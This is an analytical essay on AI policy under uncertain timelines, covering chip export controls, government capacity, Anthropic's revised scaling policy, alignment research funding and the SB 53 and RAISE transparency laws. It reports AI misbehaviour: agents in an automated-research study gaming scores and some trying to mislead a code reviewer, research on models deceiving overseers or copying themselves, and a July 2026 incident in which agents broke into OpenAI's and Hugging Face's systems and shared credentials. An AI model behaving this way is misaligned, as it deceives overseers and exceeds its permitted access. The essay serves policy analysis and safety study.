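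Some of the doubtful policies are popular. The Center for AI Policy included protecting AI models from theft in its 2025 list of eight effective and feasible proposals. Marsh agrees that security would make theft much less likely, but he notes that weak security works a little like transparency. A company that expects rivals to steal its models also has less reason to race ahead.

Following a policy through a written scenario can expose a chain of reactions that a payoff table would reduce to a single number. But the result depends on who writes the scenarios. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* compares planning around a few scenarios to planning a whole game of Othello around the opponent's most likely moves, then seeing the opponent play something else. A crisis over Taiwan alone could involve a blockade or an invasion, factories could be destroyed or captured intact,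 and the Dutch government might or might not cooperate on chipmaking machines.

Marsh's four plans also share the assumption that AGI is coming and that the United States has to decide now how to handle it, though they differ over who controls its development. None covers a future in which AI remains a normal technology for decades. The policies he chooses pass his own test but might not pass a test of timelines. The committee would probably pass both, since the worst it could do on a long timeline is produce a report before anyone needs it. The chip policy is more doubtful because it would need a few thousand trained installers and auditors, and because finding chips abroad depends partly on data centres being large and hot, which Marsh says is true only for now.

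### The hard case: export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls have had support from people who agree on little else. In 2025 both the Center for AI Policy and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted more funding for enforcement. Someone who judged a policy by the range of its supporters would rate this one highly.

The case for the controls is fairly simple on a short timeline. If the decisive period comes within a few years, China will have fewer chips during it, so the United States could put more of its resources into safety without losing its lead.

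On a long timeline, China has time to adapt. Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired by 2035, because they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. If so, the officials may have made a reasonable bet, but it depended on timelines being short.

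Marsh worries about the controls for a reason that does not depend on timelines. He wants the United States and China to reach an agreement, and smuggled chips would make one harder to verify. The controls could also make a deal more or less likely, depending on which government is reluctant. A larger American lead may persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but if China is already willing, the lead may persuade the United States that it can do without an agreement.

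Supporters of the controls have several possible replies, some of which Marsh gives himself. He thinks the United States is more likely than China to use advanced AI wisely, so its lead has some value even without a deal. Controls on chipmaking equipment also partly answer Ord's objection, because they slow the industry that chip controls encourage. A supporter could add that China had its own reasons to want a domestic chip industry. Regret is measured against what would have happened without the controls, so only the growth they caused should count against them.

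The last reply is important, but it means the case depends on facts nobody has established. The controls look better than inaction if AI arrives soon, if China would have built its chip industry anyway, or if China is the government resisting a deal. They look worse if AI arrives late and the controls greatly sped up Chinese chipmaking, or if the United States is the one resisting. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree, even though most of them expect AI soon.

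Marsh would rather use the controls as a bargaining tool. The United States would allow exports of chips that can report their location or prove how their owners are using them, which would give China less reason to smuggle chips or replace them with its own. This version would do better on a long timeline and would help verify an agreement, but it would give up some of the advantage that makes the current controls attractive to people who think the decisive years have already begun.

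## Why build government capacity before the uncertainty resolves?

Export controls are a bet on when the decisive years will come. A government that doesn't want to make that bet can instead prepare to act whenever they come. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while hiring the people, gathering the information and creating the legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

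### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, how it will help or harm people, or how best to respond.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments take years to build the capacity for oversight, so they can't wait until the AI exists.

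They don't defend the first assumption, so their argument does not address everyone. In a shorter version that July, Bullock (2026) extended the period to about 15 years and wrote that even a small chance would be enough. But he did not try to persuade readers who are certain that such AI won't arrive in their lifetimes. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to be able to follow AI development, but for their own reasons.

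The case for building capacity early depends mostly on the fourth assumption. It takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and design powers that are flexible and lawful. Officials also tend to notice exponential growth late. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year. A government that starts to prepare only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

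Winter and Bullock don't want governments to write detailed rules now, because officials are bad at predicting technology and laws are hard to change. SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, in addition to having the computing-power threshold that Dean Ball criticised. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out everything before the final run, but the $100 million threshold would still have looked out of date. California would have needed a new bill to change it, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much faster.

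### What a government would build

| Measure | What it would let a government do later |
|---|---|
| Reports from developers to an agency | Judge risks from details that companies can't safely publish |
| Published safety information | Draw on analysis by outside researchers |
| Whistleblower protection | Learn of a danger even if the company has broken no law |
| Tests by public and independent bodies | Check what companies claim about their models |
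| Secure channels between agencies and with allies | Coordinate quickly in an emergency |
| Better hiring, perhaps with a reserve corps of private-sector experts | Call on people who understand the technology |
| Voluntary security standards for developers | Keep control of a model that thieves might otherwise have copied |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Cover new kinds of model without a new law |
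| No broad ban on state AI laws before federal rules exist | Keep the rules that states are able to pass |

Audits would follow once the reporting works. None of these measures would stop a company from training or releasing a model. Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to pay most of the cost, and think almost any amount of public spending would be justified.

### What the option is worth

Suppose capacity costs $1 billion to build. If the country needs strong rules sooner than it could build that capacity from scratch, already having it prevents a loss of $50 billion, net of the cost of the rules. If the chance of this is *p*, the expected gain in billions is 50*p* − 1, so the investment breaks even at a 2 per cent chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 per cent expects to gain $4 billion, and someone who thinks it is 1 per cent expects to lose $500 million.

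Besides serving as ordinary insurance, capacity has option value because it lets the government hold off on strict rules until it is clear whether the country needs them. Suppose the rules would cost the economy $10 billion, so that the loss they prevent is really $60 billion. A government that imposes them today pays the $10 billion for certain. If it builds capacity instead, it pays $1 billion now and the $10 billion only if the need arises. The average cost is then 1 + 10*p* billion dollars, where *p* is the probability that the rules are needed. Building capacity and waiting is cheaper unless *p* is above 90 per cent.

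But this assumes the capacity is ready in time. If it takes three years to build and is needed in two, the government has spent the money and still has to improvise. Only a need that arises after the third year is a reason to build. The table applies this to three people with different expectations, assuming the need would come with little warning.

| | Need within 3 years | Need in years 4 to 10 | Gain from capacity | Gain from strict rules now |
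|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects slow progress | 1% | 9% | $3.5bn | −$4bn |
| Expects fast progress | 15% | 5% | $1.5bn | $2bn |
| Expects very fast progress | 59% | 1% | −$0.5bn | $26bn |

The most worried person gains the least from government capacity and would much rather have rules now. Some forecasters are close to this position. Lifland and colleagues think AI may well surpass top experts before 2028, but a three-year programme that began at the end of 2026 would not finish until the end of 2029.

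The table understates the value of capacity because it counts anything late as worthless. An agency with half its staff would still do better than one with none. A government worried about short timelines could also start with the quickest measures. A whistleblower law protects people from the day it takes effect, while a good testing team may take years to assemble. The table also overstates the value of strict rules, since it assumes that an unprepared government could write and enforce them well.

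Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might prove unnecessary or insufficient. If AI progress stalls, most of their measures will be redundant. If transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are already appearing, governments may have to regulate at once. People who disagree about AI will probably also disagree about whether that point has been reached.

### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

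The if-then commitments in companies' safety frameworks are an attempt to settle that question early, and Winter and Bullock recommend them as one kind of flexible rule. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out a form in which the developer also promises to delay a model until the required protections are ready.

In his main example, the capability is advising someone well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions would have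 to hold the model back, and would probably have to pause development as its models approached this capability.

People can agree to this without agreeing on when such a model will exist. Those who think it is imminent expect important protections soon, while those who think it is far off expect little more than some tests. Suppose the protections would cost $2 billion. For a sceptic who sees a 5 per cent chance of ever needing them, the expected cost is $100 million, which may be a reasonable price for ending the argument. This makes agreement easier, but the sceptic has still agreed to spending the full $2 billion in a case they think unlikely.

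Karnofsky did not think voluntary commitments would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and expected that regulation would eventually have to back them. He also suggested that early commitments include an escape clause, so that a company could continue if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025.

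### What happened when the trigger came near

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, pledging not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

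Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote to the company's old pledge already let it relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people had still taken the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that Washington had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more advanced models. RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

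Anthropic also had trouble telling whether its models had reached a threshold. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. According to Karnofsky's 2024 paper, the most informative experiments are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use tests that are easier than the real task. When a model fails an easy test, that is good evidence that it is far from the threshold, but a pass is little evidence that it has reached it.

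Karnofsky pushed for the rewrite for about a year and then led it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing the next threshold would have required a pause or slowdown. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions. But a rule that requires a company to pause or slow down if it finds these capabilities gives it a reason not to look very hard for them.

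The policy did have an effect at an earlier threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated stronger protections, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the old policy. This evidence comes from the company's own account, but it suggests that Anthropic kept its commitment when the protections were manageable and abandoned it when they might have required stopping for years.

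This is a serious problem for the idea that people can agree on a trigger and set aside their other disagreements. They also need a shared way to tell when a model has met the trigger, and someone who can make the developer act. A government with its own testers and legal powers could help most with enforcement, because it could bind every domestic company at once and remove much of Anthropic's reason for refusing to pause alone. But its testers would face the same ambiguous evidence.

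Critics differ on how much harm the rewrite did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made future coordination between companies and governments harder, though he credits it with admitting this in advance. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but came to prefer honesty about the company's limits to a pledge it would not keep, partly because Anthropic had added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will weaken their pledges without adding anything in return.

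Another problem, raised in the LessWrong forum essay *Retroactive If Then Commitments*, is that when a trigger is set years ahead, people may be used to the behaviour it describes by the time a model reaches it. Triggers written in 2020 might have included AI that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, yet development has continued.

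Anthropic has since held back a model anyway. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company announced the delay on 30 November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and urged federal pauses on AI training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, so a short delay may cost a company less than it fears.

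That month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's delay was voluntary. The company chose when to start the delay and will judge for itself when the safeguards are good enough. An if-then commitment is supposed to limit those choices.

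### Objections to preparing first

One objection to radical optionality is that it suits the AI industry by postponing restrictive rules and making taxpayers pay for the preparation. Bullock replies that companies and the public both benefit from a competent regulator, especially if a surge in public demand for regulation would otherwise produce clumsy rules. He and Winter also don't trust companies to regulate themselves, because a business has to put its shareholders first.

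Their reply doesn't address whether governments would use the capacity once they had it. If a government would act in only half the cases where it should, the break-even chance in the invented example doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. That is still low, but Anthropic found that the federal government did not act as the company's models approached their thresholds.

Others fear that governments would use the capacity too readily, or against their opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They think the Department of War abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They argue that testing models and protecting whistleblowers give a government few new ways to threaten its citizens.

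To limit the remaining risk, they rely largely on oversight by elected politicians, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. The White House is a poor check on abuse by the executive branch, as their own example suggests. One reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which would make it harder to build an expert staff there.

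Supporters of free markets say governments should mostly enforce existing laws and leave the rest to industry. They can argue that heavy regulation of nuclear power may have caused many deaths by prolonging the use of dirtier fuels. Winter and Bullock partly sympathize, but note that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They think the market-first position usually depends on an unstated belief that AI will never become that dangerous. Someone who openly holds that belief can reject the comparison, but would have to be very confident to reject cheap preparation as well. Even Dean Ball's plan for private regulators needs a capable public office to license them.

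Advocates of precaution want much more, such as a licensing system that bars any AI until its developers have shown it to be safe. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall danger if research continued in authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also wrote in April 2026 that a treaty banning frontier development had no realistic chance in the near future, so people who want one should support the modest measures while they campaign for it. An advocate of precaution could follow that advice and still consider the measures far too slow. For anyone who expects to need strong rules within three years, a stricter law's chance of passing matters less than the fact that new capacity would not be ready by then.

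## What does money for alignment research and shared infrastructure buy?

A government can only require protections that somebody knows how to build. Alignment research is meant to work out how to build them, and public institutes and shared computers let people outside the AI companies help. Few people object to paying for either, but the money may buy less safety than expected if it goes to problems companies would have solved anyway, or to tests that measure the wrong thing.

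### Four lines of research

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government and also pays outside researchers to make AI safer. Its *Our priority research areas* lists two goals: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Most of the work takes one of four approaches. The last column is a rough judgement of when each might produce useful results.

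| Line | How it works | Likely payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Researchers attack a model with tricks and hidden instructions, then train it to withstand them | Within two years |
| Interpretability | Researchers find the activity inside a model that accompanies a behaviour, then change it to see whether the behaviour changes | Some tools now, a full account of a large model perhaps in a decade |
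| Generalisation | Researchers train a model on tasks people can check, then study whether it behaves as well on tasks they can't | Perhaps a decade |
| Scalable oversight | People split work that is too hard to check into parts they can check, or have AI systems argue about it | Perhaps a decade |

Robustness research produces results soonest because a failed defence is easy to see. A company can try a fix and attack the model again the same day. It is much harder to tell whether scalable oversight works, because it is meant for tasks where people can't recognise a good answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute report that considerable effort has led to minimal progress on training AI to do such tasks reliably.

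A funder who expects transformative AI in 2028 would therefore get robustness, some interpretability tools and little else, unless AI greatly speeds up the slower lines of research. There is time for all four lines if it arrives in 2050. Alignment research as a whole is useful on either timeline, but some parts of it are useful only on the longer one.

### Who pays, and how much

| Programme | Funding |
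|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year until 2029/30 |
| The Alignment Project, a fund run by the Institute | £27m for its first round |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10m a year |
| US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data | $30m in new money |

Figures from the technology ministry, DSIT (2025), show that the Institute's budget fell by about 9 per cent from the year before, to £60 million, before accounting for inflation. The ministry describes the £60 million as enough "to maintain current operations". The Institute has more than a hundred technical staff and priority access to leading models.

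Its American counterpart is much weaker. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Center has about an eighth of the Institute's budget, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that politicians will soften its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money.

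The Center may get more money anyway. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked to raise the Center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. A bill that House Republicans hope to pass before January would give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

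The same administration wants to cut other federal research funding. Its 2027 request would reduce funding for the laboratories of NIST, the Center's parent institute, from $844 million to $729 million. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the request would also cut the National Science Foundation from $8.75 billion to about $4 billion. The Center would then have more money, but universities would have less to produce the research it uses.

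AI companies and philanthropists also pay for alignment research, but their spending is hard to total, partly because safety work and product work overlap. Some of it goes to the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

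These sums are tiny compared with investment in AI. The researchers who met in Singapore in May wrote that AI investment in 2026 was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026)). The thirtieth-largest economy produces very roughly $500 billion a year. The four programmes in the table come to about $156 million, or about three cents for every $100 of investment. This comparison leaves out the companies' own safety work, and much of the investment pays for data centres that serve customers, not for making models more capable. But even if companies spent twenty times as much on safety as these programmes do, total safety spending would be less than 1 per cent of investment.

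### Support from a government wary of regulation

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, was mostly about removing obstacles to AI companies, but it also called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, and for more federal work on evaluating models. One reason it gave was that the armed forces can't safely rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A week after the plan came out, Britain launched the Alignment Project (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*).

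In their budget slides, Gates and Szakal cite the Action Plan to justify the Center's request for an extra $17 million. They say the money would speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign markets. It would also pay for tests of cybersecurity and of chemical and biological threats, and for studies of Chinese models. Someone who cares only about competing with China and someone who cares only about bioweapons could both vote for the request, so it is a good candidate for an overdetermined policy. But they might disagree about what the Center should do first, and the published budget line doesn't show how the money would be divided.

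### Can AI do the research itself?

Human researchers are scarce and slow, so their time limits how much a grant can buy. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether AI could do some of the work. Chen was on Anthropic's fellows programme and Kirchner worked at the company.

They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick (jailbreaks), and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

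1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A second AI system read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the agent tried again.

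The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark. If a model's original score was *s*₀ and its new score is *s*, with 1 as a perfect score, the share is (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀). A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the shares from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no improvement on any one benchmark. For example, a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 60 per cent but an overall score of zero.

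The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving other agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

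The contest favored the agents. They could test a method, see what went wrong and try again about 150 times, while the people submitted ideas without testing them. The scoring rule made this a particular disadvantage, because people who couldn't run experiments had no way to learn that an idea failed on one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Taking the best of 150 noisy results also exaggerates the agents' performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

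Anthropic reports in its own summary that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average across six people's ideas. The agents' method was about 20 per cent better than the best human idea, which implies that one person closed roughly two thirds of the gap without running any experiments.

An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the computing for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours of work on one idea. If agents can do this kind of research so cheaply, a public funder can probably get more from it by paying for better benchmarks than by paying people to search for fixes.

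However, the agents depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals were versions of one published technique. Removing the literature survey cut the score from 29 to 21 per cent, though the researchers tried this only once.

They also tried the method on something close to a commercial product. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But the unfinished version had already had some alignment training, and this time Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the simulated conversations, so they were no longer an independent test. The experiment required access to Anthropic's unreleased models, which public research computers would not provide.

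### What the automated researchers can't check

Chen and colleagues chose failures with clear scores, and they warn that their results may not apply to research that lacks such scores. They also didn't test whether the improvements would last through long training on other tasks.

The researchers found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The agents usually revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning, but future models might not.

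Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could fail even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, and people use its research to judge whether the next generation is safe to deploy. Researchers can't give a powerful AI a real chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from indirect tests. People are often bad at judging such inferences, and AI that learns from their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

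Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. All three will miss it only one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but they could all miss it as often as one time in ten if they share a blind spot. Research by copies of the same AI may share more blind spots than research by different people, so more of it could make everyone more confident without making them safer. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying the AI.

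This is a good reason to keep paying people to work on the slow lines of research, especially scalable oversight. The automated work is still useful, because most of the failures that Chen and colleagues studied already harm users, and someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology would want them fixed.

### Does alignment research just sell more AI?

An AI agent that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. British ministers point publicly to this overlap between safety and commercial interests. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and says alignment research "tackles this head-on".

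If better alignment leads people to trust AI more and use it more, that is a second reason to fund alignment for people who want AI to spread, but it may be a reason not to for people who want a pause. For example, if each use of AI becomes 20 per cent less harmful but use grows by 30 per cent, total harm rises by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Any growth in use above 25 per cent would more than cancel the improvement. This calculation ignores the benefits of the extra use, but they would not reassure someone who fears that higher revenue will pay for more dangerous models.

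The best reply is that companies will do the profitable part anyway, so a government grant to make chatbots more reliable would change little, for better or worse. Public money makes more difference where no product depends on the result. According to the AI Security Institute, the Alignment Project funds economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control, and physicists at Stanford who are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Companies do some research of this kind too. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned, a finding unlikely to help sell them.

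Commercial pressure can also affect which fixes researchers look for. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities. That is sensible for a company, since customers would reject a much worse product. But if a model were dangerous enough, a government might want a fix that made it safer but less useful, and this study excluded such fixes.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

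A funder also needs to know whether a better score means a safer model. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, compared many models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capability. More capable models scored better on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore present gains in general capability as progress on safety, and a funder could pay for improvements that would have come with the next model anyway.

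Chen and colleagues' study avoids some of this problem by comparing each model with itself before and after training. Their capability check rejects methods that make a model less capable but not those that make it more capable, so it doesn't rule the problem out. Still, half an hour of training, mostly on the model's own answers, is unlikely to have made the model much more capable in general.

Benchmarks can also fail by being too artificial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as deceiving people strategically or copying itself. None gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The reviewers called loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence was weak, not that the risk was low. The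 studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so the evidence may have changed since.

They recommend steady investment in better evaluations. Some of these would also be useful to people who doubt that AI will escape control, because criminals could exploit an AI's ability to persuade people or copy itself. But they warn that a realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, a limit that more money would not remove.

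### Is money the bottleneck?

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60, or about 7 per cent. Assessors shortlisted only 101 proposals, and most of those received grants, which averaged about £450,000. The low success rate may therefore reflect a shortage of good proposals rather than of money, though assessors might have shortlisted more if they had had more to spend.

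In February the UK government promised a second funding round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the Institute expected to offer other academic grants. Intermittent funding is poorly suited to research that may take a decade, because students and universities need to know there will be jobs afterwards.

The shortage of computing power is more obvious. The Center for AI Policy argued in 2025 that academics had promising ideas for explaining how models reach their outputs but too few computers to pursue them. Experiments by Chen and colleagues, who have published their code, suggest that some useful work now needs only one processor at a time. The $30 million for American research computing could pay for a lot of this work, though not for experiments on the largest models.

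Besides money, the American centre needs a permanent director and permission to publish, neither of which depends on its budget. Shared infrastructure is worth its cost only if others can use it. If only the White House sees a test result, a hospital can't use it to choose software and a university can't use it to improve the test.

Even published research helps only if companies use it. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. One of their clearest examples is protecting children from AI-generated abuse images, where the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacles are agreeing on standards, getting companies to adopt them, and building safeguards that users can't easily remove.

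## What do transparency rules reveal, and what do they leave hidden?

A developer may know how to prevent an incident and still not do it, and transparency laws give outsiders some means of checking whether it does. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on disclosure to keep developers safe and accountable.

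Both laws apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million the year before.

### From framework to release

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a large developer duties at each stage of a model's life:

1. The developer publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves.
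2. While staff use a model inside the company, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use.
3. By the day of release, the developer publishes a report on the model. This covers its intended uses, the results of the risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators took part.
4. If a "critical safety incident" happens, the developer tells the Office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

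The developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, along with anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. People mainly worried about discrimination or surveillance will learn little from these documents.

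New York's lawmakers replaced much of their own bill with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text from the New York State Senate still differs from SB 53 in several ways:

| | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
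| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
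| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

$1 million is about 18 hours of revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but neither law sets a penalty if they don't.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more information to the regulator and less to the public. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on the risks of each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only where this would help people assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which runs the Office, has been able to demand documents and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or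 €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

### What counts as an incident?

SB 53 and RAISE list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
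- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The wording of the first item leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, neither law would require the company to report the theft unless somebody was hurt. Signatories of the EU Code would have to report it within five days.

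An attack in July 2026 shows how much can depend on the definition. A group of OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes how the agents exchanged credentials and techniques through notes in a shared file store. There are no known deaths or injuries, so the fourth category is the most likely to apply. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and whether the company designed its tests to provoke such behaviour.

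OpenAI disclosed much about the attack anyway, and its staff described it at a security conference. But Clark couldn't establish whether the company had kept training the same model afterwards, and he urged OpenAI to say. Clark works for a competitor, but his question is reasonable. SB 53 doesn't require an answer, since an incident report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

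### What is known about compliance

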